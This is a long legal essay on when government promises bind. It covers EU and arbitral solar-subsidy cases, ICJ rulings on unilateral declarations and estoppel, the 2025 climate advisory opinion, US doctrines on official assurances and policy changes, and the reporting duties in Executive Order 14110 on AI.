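The idea of a prudent business comes from the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which holds that a "prudent and circumspect" operator cannot complain of a change it could have foreseen. The court's *Agrenergy* judgment (2019) concerned two Italian companies whose solar plants began operating in February 2012. A 2011 decree had offered generous rates, but plants that started after August 2011 needed a high enough place on a register to qualify, and the government could revise the scheme once its annual cost reached €6 billion.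 The state energy company, GSE, published a running total of the cost on its website.

The total reached €6 billion in March 2012. GSE did not open the register for the second half of the year, and in July a new decree cut the rates. The judges thought a prudent operator should have foreseen this possibility from the published rules, although they left the final decision to the Italian courts. The reasoning is close to that in *Solar Century*, but the Italian companies had a weaker complaint because their cost limit was in the decree that offered the subsidy, whereas the British developers had to find theirs in a separate Treasury document.

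The operators in *Anie* (2021) had a stronger case because they already received the subsidy under 20-year agreements with GSE when an Italian decree-law of 2014 reduced or delayed their payments. The European Court of Justice still held that EU law did not prevent the cuts, again subject to checks by the Italian court, because they affected only payments that were not yet due. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency reproduces the ruling in *CJEU Joined Cases C-798/18 and C-799/18 / Judgment* (2021). According to a Danish summary, the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2021.87* (2021), it also mattered that the scheme's terms allowed adjustments and unilateral changes. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, who advised the judges, had likewise concluded that operators could not expect the same benefits for the full contract term, as pv magazine's *EU law permits member states to amend or withdraw FIT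 payment terms* (2020) reports.

A British household with a feed-in tariff was better protected than an Italian company with a signed agreement because the British minister had tried to make his cut under the Energy Act, which did not allow it. Italy used a decree-law, which has the force of a statute, so Italian operators could not argue that the cut lacked statutory authority. The British government could also have asked Parliament to change the Act.

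One weakness of the "prudent and circumspect" test is that subsidy cuts make later cuts easier to foresee. The Italian government justified its 2012 decree partly by pointing out that other European countries were reducing their support. If a prudent investor must take every such change into account, a government will owe investors less the more often it breaks its word.

### Fair and equitable treatment

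Foreign investors may be able to avoid these rules by suing under an investment treaty. States that sign one agree to protect each other's investors, and usually let them bring claims before a panel of arbitrators instead of a national court. The most important treaty for renewable energy has been the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994. In *Anie*, the Italian operators could not rely on it because they were suing their own state.

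Most investment treaties, including the Energy Charter Treaty, promise investors "fair and equitable treatment". Arbitrators have often read this very general phrase as protecting the expectations that an investor reasonably had when it invested. Some find such an expectation only where the state made a specific commitment to the investor, while others accept that a law designed to attract investment can be enough, at least if the state later changes it drastically. Arbitrators do not have to follow earlier awards, so two panels can reach different conclusions about the same law.

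A Spanish royal decree of 2007 offered solar producers high fixed rates and provided that later revisions would not affect existing plants. Investors built far more than the government had planned for. Spain also kept electricity prices below the cost of the system, which left a debt of more than €20 billion. In 2010 the government limited the number of hours and years for which solar plants could receive the fixed rate. From 2013 it replaced the fixed rates with payments meant to give a standard efficient plant a reasonable return over its lifetime.

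In *Charanne v Spain* (2016), a Dutch and a Luxembourg company with shares in a Spanish solar business claimed just under €18 million for the 2010 changes. They lost by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2007 decree was general legislation, and that treating it as a specific commitment to everyone who qualified would place too great a limit on the state's power to regulate. The arbitrators did not consider Spain's brochure promoting solar investment, "The sun can be yours", specific enough either. Spain's Supreme Court had ruled before the companies invested that the government could change the rates, and the arbitrators thought a careful investor would have known this. The dissenting arbitrator thought that a state which offers a benefit to anyone who meets certain conditions creates an expectation in those who then meet them.

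*Eiser v Spain* (2017) concerned the later and much deeper cuts. A British investment fund and its Luxembourg subsidiary had put more than €120 million into three solar thermal plants. The arbitrators unanimously awarded them €128 million. They accepted that the treaty did not entitle investors to unchanging laws, but held that it protected them from a fundamental change that took no account of existing plants. They found that the new rules had destroyed almost all the value of the investment. They distinguished *Charanne* because the 2010 changes had been far less severe.

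The two awards are compatible on their facts, but their reasoning differs. In *Charanne*, the majority looked mainly for a promise, as an English court would. In *Eiser*, the arbitrators looked mainly at how much the state had changed the rules and how badly this hurt the investors. The *Eiser* approach protects investors who never received a specific promise, but makes it harder for a government to know in advance which reforms it will have to pay for.

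### Collecting the money

In June 2020, a review committee annulled the *Eiser* investors' award because one arbitrator had not disclosed his professional relationship with the consulting firm whose experts had calculated the investors' losses. Other investors won similar claims, however, and Spain has resisted paying awards that together exceed €1 billion.

EU law is the main obstacle for investors. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2018 and 2021 that an investor from one EU country cannot use treaty arbitration against another EU country, because arbitrators might decide questions of EU law without supervision by the EU's courts. The European Commission also treats compensation for lost subsidies as a new subsidy, which needs its approval. In March 2025 it decided that Spain could not lawfully pay a €101 million award to investors linked to the French fund Antin. Lexxion's *Legitimate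 Expectations and the “Right” to State Aid* describes a 2021 judgment that offers investors little help here, because it held that only EU institutions can create a legitimate expectation about such aid and that no business has a right to receive it.

Investors have therefore gone to courts outside the EU. Under the ICSID Convention, a treaty on investment arbitration, member countries must treat an award like a final judgment of their own courts. The High Court of Australia held in 2023 that Spain could not use state immunity to block recognition of the Antin award, and the English Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion in 2024. That year a US appeals court also allowed investors to proceed with claims to enforce awards against Spain. To collect payment, investors must still find Spanish assets they can legally seize, and embassies and most other property used for public purposes are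 protected.

Spain, the UK and the EU all left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2025. Under its terms, investments made before a country leaves keep their protection for another 20 years, although EU governments dispute that this applies to investments from one EU country in another.

### Whether investors deserve more protection

Critics complain that investment treaties let companies enforce expectations that citizens cannot. Geraldine Finucane's case supports this complaint. She lost despite a clear promise from ministers, whereas the arbitrators in *Eiser* ruled for investors who had only a general decree.

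Investors can reply that their losses are specific and easy to measure. A company cannot move a solar plant to another country when the rules change, so a government can attract the money with generous terms and cut them once the plant is built. Foreign investors cannot vote against that government. Arbitrators normally award money instead of ordering the state to restore the subsidy, so the government can still change its policy if it is willing to pay. But a large enough award can discourage a government from changing its policy, and taxpayers or electricity customers have to pay it.

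The reply is a good reason to give weight to reliance but a much weaker one for treating foreign investors better than local ones. Many Spanish families had put their savings into small solar plants under the same decree. Their money was just as hard to recover, and their votes could do little to stop a cut that lowered costs for everyone else. They had to rely on Spain's own courts, which upheld the reforms.

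Governments can reduce investors' losses without a treaty by protecting unfinished projects when they close a subsidy scheme. The British grace period of 2014 did this for both domestic and foreign developers. But the government decided how much a developer had to have done to qualify, and the companies in *Solar Century* had projects that did not.

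## Promises between states

The investors could take Spain to arbitration because a treaty gave private companies that right. Most pledges between governments carry no such right, so only another government can try to enforce them. The main forum is the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. It can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and no citizen or company can sue there.

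A government that complains to the International Court of Justice about another state's broken pledge usually has to show that the other state meant to bind itself in law, or that the complaining government lost out by relying on what the other state said. It cannot use legitimate expectations, the doctrine that helped Pamela Coughlan.

### The French nuclear tests

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972. Its main site, Mururoa atoll, was about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia and New Zealand brought cases against France at the ICJ in May 1973. France replied that the court plainly had no jurisdiction, and never appeared. In June 1973 the court made an interim order that France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory, but France carried out two more series of tests.

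During 1974 French officials began to say that the tests would move underground:

- On 8 June the President's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions once that summer's tests were over.
- On 10 June the French embassy in Wellington told New Zealand that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events".
- On 25 July the President told a press conference he had made it clear that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last.
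- On 25 September the Foreign Minister told the UN General Assembly that France had taken steps to continue its programme underground the following year.
- On 11 October the Defence Minister said twice at a press conference that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. Someone pointed out that the phrase "in the normal course of events" was missing this time, and the minister confirmed it.

Australia's Attorney-General, Lionel Murphy, told the Senate that the French Foreign Minister's words fell far short of an undertaking and that France was still reserving the right to test in the atmosphere.

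In the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the majority held that France had already bound itself to stop atmospheric nuclear tests. A state that publicly declares what it will do, intending to be bound, must act accordingly. The declaration can be spoken or written, and it binds the state even if other states do not reply, accept it or give anything in return. The judges based the rule on good faith, because states that hear such a declaration may place confidence in it.

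France had never said it was accepting a legal obligation, so the judges inferred its intention from the circumstances. They read the statements together and gave most weight to the President's, since a head of state speaks for the state. They thought the Defence Minister's answer in October removed any qualification implied by "in the normal course of events". The officials had been speaking publicly about the tests that were before the ICJ, and had to assume that other governments might rely on what they said.

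The judges then decided, by nine votes to six, that Australia's claim no longer had any object, because Australia had wanted the tests to stop and France now had a legal duty to stop them. The judges therefore never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful.

This is a generous reading of some press conferences, especially since the judges said in the same judgment that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted restrictively. France had always maintained that its tests broke no rule of international law. The finding was also convenient, because it let the court end a case against an absent and defiant government without ruling on the legality of its weapons programme. But if the judges had dismissed the statements as mere politics, France could have calmed its neighbours with assurances and then resumed testing whenever it liked.

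France was bound only by what it had announced. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, and the ICJ refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

### A remark about Bamako

The ICJ was much less willing to find a binding promise in a dispute between Mali and Burkina Faso, then called Upper Volta. After the two countries fought over their border in December 1974, a commission of the Organization of African Unity tried to mediate. On 11 April 1975 Mali's head of state told a news agency that his government would comply even if the commission decided that the border ran through Bamako, Mali's capital.

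In June 1975, a legal sub-commission proposed a border line between Burkina Faso and Mali. Burkina Faso later argued that an earlier remark by Mali's head of state had bound Mali to accept the result. Mali called the remark "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences", and pointed out that the commission had no power to make binding decisions.

A chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) ruled for Mali on this point. The judges said that whether a declaration was binding depended entirely on the state's intention, and that they had to be even more cautious when it had no particular addressee. They distinguished the French case because France could commit itself only through a unilateral declaration. It could hardly have negotiated a settlement with Australia and New Zealand without undermining its claim that the tests were lawful. Mali and Burkina Faso, by contrast,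 could have signed an agreement to accept the commission's conclusions, but had not.

The point about the addressee is hard to reconcile with *Nuclear Tests*, where the judges relied on the fact that France had addressed the whole world. The different results are better explained by whether the states could have made an ordinary agreement. That reasoning also counts against treating most summit declarations, including those on AI, as binding, because governments that meet to agree a text can usually make it a treaty if they want to.

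### Who may speak for a state, and when it may withdraw

The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, drew ten guiding principles from these judgments and from other examples. Lawyers use them to argue about what the law is, though they are not a treaty. The principles cover only formal declarations by which a state intends to create obligations. The Commission admitted that in practice it is often hard to tell whether a state's legal obligation comes from its intention or from the expectations it has raised in others.

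A declaration binds a state only if the speaker has the authority to make it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have this authority because of their office. Other ministers and officials may have it in their own field, if the state has authorised them to speak for it.

Foreign governments are better placed than citizens to rely on a promise that an official had no power to make, since citizens usually lose such cases. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was void in Colombian law because he had no authority to make such a commitment, but the International Law Commission observed that Colombia had not challenged its validity internationally. It is sensible for the promising state to bear this risk, because it can check its own minister's powers much more easily than a neighbour can.

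The terms must be clear and specific, and any doubt about their scope favours the state that made the declaration. This resembles the English requirement of a clear and unqualified promise. Several statements can together create an obligation that none would have created alone, as the French ones did. The reactions of other states also help to show what a declaration meant. In 1995, for example, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council made statements at the Conference on Disarmament, and states without nuclear weapons doubted that these statements were binding. The Commission thought the content of the statements justified the doubts.

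A state may withdraw a binding declaration, but not arbitrarily. The Commission listed three matters to consider:

1. Whether the declaration has any terms about withdrawal.
2. How far the states to which the obligation is owed have relied on it.
3. How far there has been a fundamental change in circumstances.

Reliance therefore has a different role here than in Lord Carnwath's stricter version of the English test. A unilateral declaration can become binding without anyone relying on it, but reliance makes it harder to withdraw. The Commission's list of factors relevant to withdrawal is open-ended and does not mention elections. The state owes the obligation whichever party governs, and a new government would probably struggle to argue that its election was a fundamental change of circumstances, because the Commission tied that ground to the strict rule for ending treaties.

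### British undertakings on the Chagos Islands

A state that cannot prove an intention to be bound may still be able to rely on estoppel. In the ICJ's later case between Bolivia and Chile, Bolivia took four conditions from a 2015 arbitration over the Chagos Islands, and Chile did not dispute them:

1. A state made clear and consistent representations, by words, conduct or silence.
2. Someone with authority to speak for the state on the matter made them.
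3. They led the other state to act to its detriment, suffer some prejudice, or give the first state a benefit.
4. The other state was entitled to rely on them.

Like *Bancoult (No 2)*, the arbitration concerned the islands that Britain had cleared for an American military base. Britain governed them as a dependency of its colony Mauritius until 1965, when it separated them from the colony with the agreement of Mauritian ministers. In exchange, Britain undertook to compensate Mauritius, let it keep fishing rights as far as practicable, return the islands when Britain no longer needed them for defence, and preserve the benefit of any oil or minerals for Mauritius.

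On 1 April 2010 Britain declared a protected area around the islands and planned to ban all fishing there. Mauritius brought a claim under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Britain replied that it had never intended the 1965 understanding to be legally binding. It also argued that the understanding could not have been binding under British constitutional law, since Mauritius was then a colony.

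The five arbitrators unanimously held that Britain's undertakings on fishing, the return of the islands, and oil and minerals were binding. *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration (Mauritius v. United Kingdom)* (2015), a summary from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case, explains that Britain had given the undertakings in return for Mauritian agreement, which the arbitrators took as a sign that it meant to be bound. Britain also repeated them many times after Mauritius became independent in 1968. Whatever their legal force in 1965, estoppel prevented Britain from later denying that they were binding.

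A promise that a government makes to its own colony may have no force between states, so it mattered that Britain repeated its assurances after Mauritius became independent in 1968. Britain could have stopped repeating the promise or called it purely political. Instead, it kept the islands and continued to reassure the government that had given them up.

The arbitrators also found that Britain had consulted Mauritius poorly, giving it too little information about the protected area and engaging with it far less than with the United States. According to the PCA, Britain had created "reasonable expectations" that Mauritius would have further chances to respond before any decision, but then announced the protected area without providing them.

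This resembles the procedural expectation that Greenpeace enforced over nuclear power. But the arbitrators had jurisdiction only over disputes about the Convention, and they used the expectation to decide whether Britain had met its duty under the Convention to have due regard for Mauritius's rights. They did not have to decide whether disappointing an expectation would be unlawful without a treaty.

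### Why Bolivia could not make Chile negotiate

In 2013 Bolivia asked the ICJ to declare that Chile had to negotiate an agreement granting Bolivia "fully sovereign access" to the Pacific. It did not claim a right to the coast itself, which it had lost to Chile in a war that began in 1879. Bolivia had accepted that loss in a 1904 peace treaty, but over the following century Chilean governments said many times that they were willing to discuss giving it a way to the sea.

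The International Court of Justice (2018) examined each of the main exchanges between Bolivia and Chile and found that none created an obligation. Signed minutes from 1920 record that Chile was willing to seek an outlet to the sea for Bolivia north of the port of Arica, but also that Bolivia's foreign minister said the declarations created no rights or obligations. In 1950 the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes about opening negotiations. States often make treaties this way, but the second state normally repeats the first one's text and accepts it, and Chile answered in different words.

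Bolivia's best evidence was perhaps the Charaña Declaration of 1975, which both presidents signed. They agreed to continue a dialogue on issues that included Bolivia's landlocked situation. Chile then offered a strip of coast in exchange for an equal area of Bolivian land. The offer required Peru's consent, and the talks failed after Peru proposed that the three countries share sovereignty over part of the area. The judges accepted that these negotiations had been meaningful. But they thought the declaration's language, such as "atmosphere of fraternity and cordiality", was political, and the declaration did not specifically mention sovereign access to the sea.

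The International Court of Justice also held that Chile's unilateral statements expressed a willingness to negotiate with Bolivia but did not oblige Chile to do so. In 1951, for example, a Chilean president had said that his government was willing "to give an ear to any Bolivian proposal" that met certain conditions.

Bolivia also argued estoppel, which it said does not depend on any intention to be bound. Chile replied that Bolivia had not shown how it had relied on the statements or been harmed by them. The judges rejected this argument too.

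Finally, Bolivia said that Chile's many statements over the years had given it a legitimate expectation of recovering access to the sea. IAReporter, a news service on investment arbitration, reported in *International Court of Justice finds no principle of legitimate expectations* that the judges found no such principle in general international law. Arbitrators do protect foreign investors' expectations, as they did in *Eiser*, but they do so under treaty clauses that require fair and equitable treatment. Agreeing to those clauses does not mean that states have accepted a rule for every promise they make to one another.

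The difference is justified. Domestic courts developed the doctrine because a patient or a taxpayer has little power over a public authority and usually cannot bargain for a binding commitment. A state can ask for a treaty, and if the other side refuses, it knows it has no binding commitment. This argument is less convincing when one state is much weaker. Mauritian ministers in 1965 could hardly have insisted on a treaty, but their successors could rely on estoppel because Britain had obtained something in return for its promises.

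A few months of French statements created an obligation when decades of Chilean ones did not, because the French statements all concerned one definite act that France could carry out alone. Chile said it was ready to talk, on changing conditions, about a result that also depended on Bolivia and at times on Peru. Repeating an offer to talk does not turn it into a promise. If it did, governments would have reason to avoid talks over disputed territory, since any friendly communiqué could later be used against them.

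Bolivia might not have gained much by winning. States with a duty to negotiate must do so in good faith and be ready to consider changing their position, but they generally need not reach an agreement.

### Climate targets and a duty from elsewhere

A pledge can also matter in law when the duty comes from another source. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate target and submits it as a nationally determined contribution (NDC). In July 2025, at the UN General Assembly's request, the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. Such an opinion does not bind states, although Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*, a law firm's commentary, notes that it carries significant legal weight.

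The Paris Agreement separates preparing a target from achieving it. Article 4 requires each party to "prepare, communicate and maintain" successive nationally determined contributions (NDCs) that it intends to achieve, and to pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" them. A government therefore breaks the agreement if it never submits an NDC, but not merely by missing one, because its duty is to pursue measures rather than to deliver the result. Germany's Federal Climate Protection Act, by contrast, made reaching the 2030 target itself a legal duty.

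However, the ICJ did not leave states free to do whatever they had put in their NDCs. According to the American Society of International Law, the judges said that parties to the Paris Agreement must "act with due diligence" in taking measures suited to their responsibilities and capabilities. Due diligence requires the effort that one could reasonably expect of a state in its position. IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* adds that the judges treated limiting warming to 1.5°C as the agreement's primary temperature goal, which suggests the purpose of that effort.

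States also have duties outside the treaty. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, points to the duty under customary international law to prevent significant environmental harm across borders. Customary law comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it, so a state doesn't have to sign anything to be bound by it. The judges said that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. They rejected the argument of some high-emitting countries that the climate treaties should take precedence in defining their obligations, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025).

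The legal standard for a country's diligence comes from outside its nationally determined contribution (NDC). A wealthy country that submits a very weak NDC and meets it easily has kept its pledge, but it may still have failed to take proper care. Another country might submit an ambitious NDC, pass serious measures and narrowly miss the target because of a cold winter, yet may have shown all the diligence the law requires.

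The NDC would still be useful evidence. A government that told the world it could cut emissions by half will struggle to argue later that a much smaller cut was the most it could manage. That could discourage ambitious pledges, much as Germany's 40% target gave the Pellworm farmers no help because it exceeded the legal minimum. Unlike in that case, however, a government under a due diligence standard also takes a risk by pledging too little.

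The duty of care also limits what a government gains by leaving a treaty. Canada ended its obligations under the Kyoto Protocol by withdrawing from it, but a state that leaves the Paris Agreement still has its duties under customary law. To enforce those duties, however, another state would have to find a court with jurisdiction over the one that left, and then show what proper care required of that particular country.

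### How a court tells a binding text from a political one

When a text does not specify its legal effect, judges look for an objective intention to be bound. They consider the words, the subject and the circumstances, and do not simply accept what either government later says it meant. The cases between states suggest the following signs of that intention.

| What a court examines | Points towards a legal obligation | Points towards a political statement |
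|---|---|---|
| Verbs | "Shall", "undertakes", "agrees to" | "Is willing to", "intends to", "should" |
| Content | A list of commitments that each side has accepted | An account of talks, or of shared aims and feelings |
| Subject | A specific act, such as ending atmospheric tests | A broad topic, such as "the maritime issue" |
| Legal clauses | Provisions on entry into force or on settling disputes | A clause that the text creates no rights or obligations |
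| Exchanged documents | The second state accepts the first state's exact text | Each state uses its own wording |
| Circumstances | The promise was part of a bargain, or the state had no other practical way to commit itself | The states could easily have made a formal agreement and did not |

An express clause denying legal effect is the most useful sign, because it leaves a court little to infer. The title of a document is much less reliable. In *Bolivia v Chile*, the International Court of Justice recalled its statement in an earlier case that no rule prevents a joint communiqué from being an international agreement. It also recalled its holding in a case between Qatar and Bahrain that signed minutes of a meeting could be an international agreement if they listed commitments the two sides had accepted.

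How a state officially handles a document also proves little about whether it is binding. Bolivia thought it significant that Chile had included the Charaña Declaration in its own Treaty Series, but Chile answered that the series contained many documents that were not treaties. The judges went by the wording and did not find the declaration binding, even though it was signed by two presidents, who have full authority to bind their states.

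A binding treaty can also contain provisions that impose no firm duty, so a court has to read each clause separately. On the last day of the Paris negotiations in 2015, the American delegation noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. It feared that such a legal duty would need US Senate approval and insisted on a change, so the adopted text uses "should" instead.

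## US law and the rescission of Executive Order 14110

US federal courts have no general doctrine of legitimate expectations. A federal judge would not ask, as the English judges did in *Coughlan*, whether it was fair to break a promise. Americans rely instead on narrower rules, which require the government to honour its contracts, agencies to follow their own regulations, and an agency that changes a policy to explain why. These rules give little help against a president who revokes an executive order, as Donald Trump did on 20 January 2025 with Joe Biden's order on AI.

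### Why an official's word rarely binds the government

People who trust what a federal official tells them usually do so at their own risk. In 1945 the Merrill brothers, who farmed in Idaho, applied to a federal agency to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the agency's local committee that they were sowing most of it on land already planted with winter wheat, and the committee assured them that the whole crop was insurable. After a drought destroyed most of the crop, the agency refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded land. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court ruled for the agency by five to four. The regulations were published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and bound everyone whether or not they had read them. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to assume that every farmer even knew the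 Federal Register existed.

Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The office gave him an out-of-date answer. He took extra work driving a school bus and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that he could not use estoppel to recover the money, because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorised the payment by statute. The Court did not rule out estoppel against the government in every case, but noted that it had reversed every finding of such estoppel it had reviewed.

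Like the English rule that limits what a council can promise, the decision protects the legislature but harms people who were not careless, including Richmond, who seems to have done everything he should have.

A contract gives much better protection. In the 1980s, US regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by agreeing to favourable accounting treatment. Congress prohibited that treatment in 1989, which left some of the banks with less capital than the law required. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay damages. Congress could still change the law, but the government had agreed to bear the cost if it did.

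The Constitution also forbids the government to take a person's property without a fair procedure, and "property" can include a benefit that official practice entitles someone to. Robert Sindermann had taught in Texas state colleges for ten years when his college declined to renew his contract. The college had no formal tenure system, but its faculty guide encouraged satisfactory teachers to feel that their posts were permanent. In *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), the Supreme Court held that he should have a chance to prove that this gave him a legitimate claim to his job. If he proved it, the college owed him a hearing. This protection is the closest American equivalent to a procedural expectation, but it covers an individual's existing benefit and would not help someone who wants the government to keep a national policy.

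Agencies must also follow their own regulations while these remain in force. Joseph Accardi, an Italian facing deportation, asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to let him stay, a decision that the Attorney General's regulations left to the board's own judgement. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had already circulated a list of "unsavory characters" he wanted to deport, which included Accardi. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held that Accardi could try to prove this, because the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision while those regulations were in force. Accardi failed to prove it and lost the following year. Officials can escape the obligation by changing the rules first, as they can under the English rule in *Lumba* and *Mandalia*.

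### Changing a policy with reasons

Most American disputes about abandoned policies depend on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In 1981, after Ronald Reagan's election, regulators rescinded a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm* (1983) that the regulators had not justified the rescission because they had never considered requiring airbags alone. Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess the costs and benefits of its programmes. The majority's holding is consistent with that view, since it lets new officials weigh the same facts differently if they give reasons.

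The Federal Communications Commission had tolerated isolated swearing on television, but then decided that a single expletive could be indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). It held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old.

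An agency that changes a policy must explain the change more fully if people have relied heavily on the old one. From 1978 the Labor Department accepted that car dealers need not pay overtime to service advisers, the employees who sell repairs and maintenance. In 2011 it reversed this position with almost no explanation, although dealers had negotiated pay agreements based on it for decades. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the new rule.

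*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) involved about 700,000 people who had come to the US as children and lacked lawful immigration status. A 2012 policy known as DACA let them apply to stay and work for renewable two-year periods. The first Trump administration ended it in 2017. The government argued that nobody could have relied on the policy, because the memorandum that created it had disclaimed any substantive rights. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the disclaimer affected the strength of any reliance, but the department had to assess this itself before ending the policy. The department had not done so, and the government lost five to four.

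On this point *Regents* is more generous than *Gaines-Cooper*, where a warning in the preface of a tax booklet largely defeated the taxpayers' claim. But the DACA recipients won only a fresh decision. The department could still end the policy if it first considered their jobs, studies and families and explained its decision. Under *Coughlan*, an English judge could also have decided whether the explanation was good enough.

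### Hedged guidance and flavoured e-cigarettes

In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (April 2025), the Supreme Court applied the change-in-position doctrine to a long series of official hints. A 2009 Act prohibits the sale of new tobacco products unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds them "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In 2016 the FDA decided that the Act covered e-cigarettes, which made most of those on the market illegal without its authorisation. It delayed enforcement so that manufacturers could apply, and a court later set a deadline of 9 September 2020 for applications.

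More than 500 companies submitted applications covering over 6.5 million products. Two of them, Triton and Vapetasia, made flavoured e-cigarette liquids. The FDA rejected their applications in 2021, and they sued, arguing that the agency had not followed its own guidance. A federal appeals court agreed with them.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling. Justice Alito wrote that the change-in-position doctrine exists because agencies should not mislead the businesses they regulate. A court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy. If it did, the court asks whether the agency showed that it was aware of the change, gave good reasons for it and considered any serious reliance on the old policy.

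The companies argued that the FDA had changed the evidence it required. In 2018 the agency had shown applicants a slide stating that "no specific studies" were required. The companies submitted a review of the scientific literature, and Vapetasia added a survey in which 83% of respondents credited e-cigarettes with helping them quit smoking. The FDA wanted a randomised trial, a study that followed the same people over time, or something comparably reliable.

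Alito read the slide together with everything else the FDA had told applicants. An official at the same meeting had talked about what was "likely" in "most situations". In 2019 the FDA had described literature reviews as "a less robust form of support". Alito found that the FDA had made no firm commitment about the minimum evidence, so it had not gone back on one. The companies' own review also weakened their case, because it had found too little evidence to tell whether flavours helped people to stop smoking.

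The companies also had a more troubling document, an internal memorandum of July 2021 in which the FDA called the lack of a trial or long-term study a "fatal flaw" that would probably lead it to reject an application. The FDA replaced this in August with a more flexible memorandum, which it withdrew eight days later. The companies suspected that officials had secretly applied the stricter July memorandum. But US courts presume that officials act properly unless a claimant makes a strong showing of bad faith, and Alito accepted the FDA's assurance that neither memorandum had affected its decisions. In *Lumba*, by contrast, the claimants had proof that officials were applying a secret policy.

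The FDA had also faulted the companies for not comparing their sweet flavours with tobacco-flavoured products. Alito admitted that the FDA had never explicitly asked for that comparison, but he thought it followed naturally from the guidance, in which the agency had asked for comparisons between products and expressed concern about the appeal of sweet flavours to children.

The companies next argued that they had relied on the FDA's enforcement priorities. In 2020 the FDA had announced that it would concentrate on flavoured e-cigarettes sold in cartridges, and Triton and Vapetasia, which sold bottled liquid, had hoped for gentler treatment. But the FDA had also listed any product whose marketing was likely to attract minors. Alito held that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not serious reliance. He contrasted the companies' position with the decades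 of industry practice in *Encino*, since they were among the first applicants under a new system and had no similar history to rely on.

The applicants did better on their marketing plans, which described measures such as age checks and limits on quantities. The FDA had called such plans "critical" and then declined to read them "for the sake of efficiency". In the Supreme Court, it did not challenge the finding that this was unlawful, but argued that the error was harmless because it had later read very similar plans from other companies and rejected those too. The justices thought the appeals court had made harmlessness too hard for an agency to show, and sent the case back for it to reconsider. An applicant can therefore prove that an agency broke a clear assurance and still get no remedy, much as an English claimant can if consultation would have made no difference.

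*Wages* gives agencies a reason to keep their guidance vague, which was also Rebecca Williams's worry about *Gaines-Cooper*. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, saw the FDA's vagueness as reasonable flexibility about what form good evidence could take. That seems fair for a new product that nobody had studied for long, but it is less reassuring for a small manufacturer that has to decide which study to pay for. Alito also assumed, without deciding, that the doctrine covers positions an agency has taken in non-binding guidance. A later court could hold that it does not, which would exclude most informal pledges.

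### The repeal of the greenhouse-gas finding

In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. Health and environmental groups and a number of states challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. The central dispute is whether the Clean Air Act lets the agency regulate vehicle emissions because of their effect on the global climate.

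Reliance cannot decide a dispute of this kind by itself. If the Act does not let the agency regulate, reliance might get companies and states more time to adapt, but it could not keep the limits in place. The challengers can win without relying on that argument if the Act requires the agency to regulate. Reliance is still a stronger reason for closer scrutiny here than in *Wages*, because the finding stood for 16 years and carmakers designed vehicles around the limits based on it.

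### What Biden ordered

On 30 October 2023, Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). In it, he described AI as holding "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Among many other tasks, he directed federal agencies to write guidelines for testing AI systems, address discrimination by automated tools in areas such as housing and employment, and set rules for the government's own use of AI.

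The order's main obligation for private companies was a duty to report. Using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, Biden told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Outside estimates for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, were around 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the general threshold. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them.

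Like most executive orders, Executive Order 14110 ended with a clause saying that it created no right or benefit enforceable against the United States. Heathrow Hub had signed a similar disclaimer, but the government does not negotiate the closing clause of an executive order with anyone.

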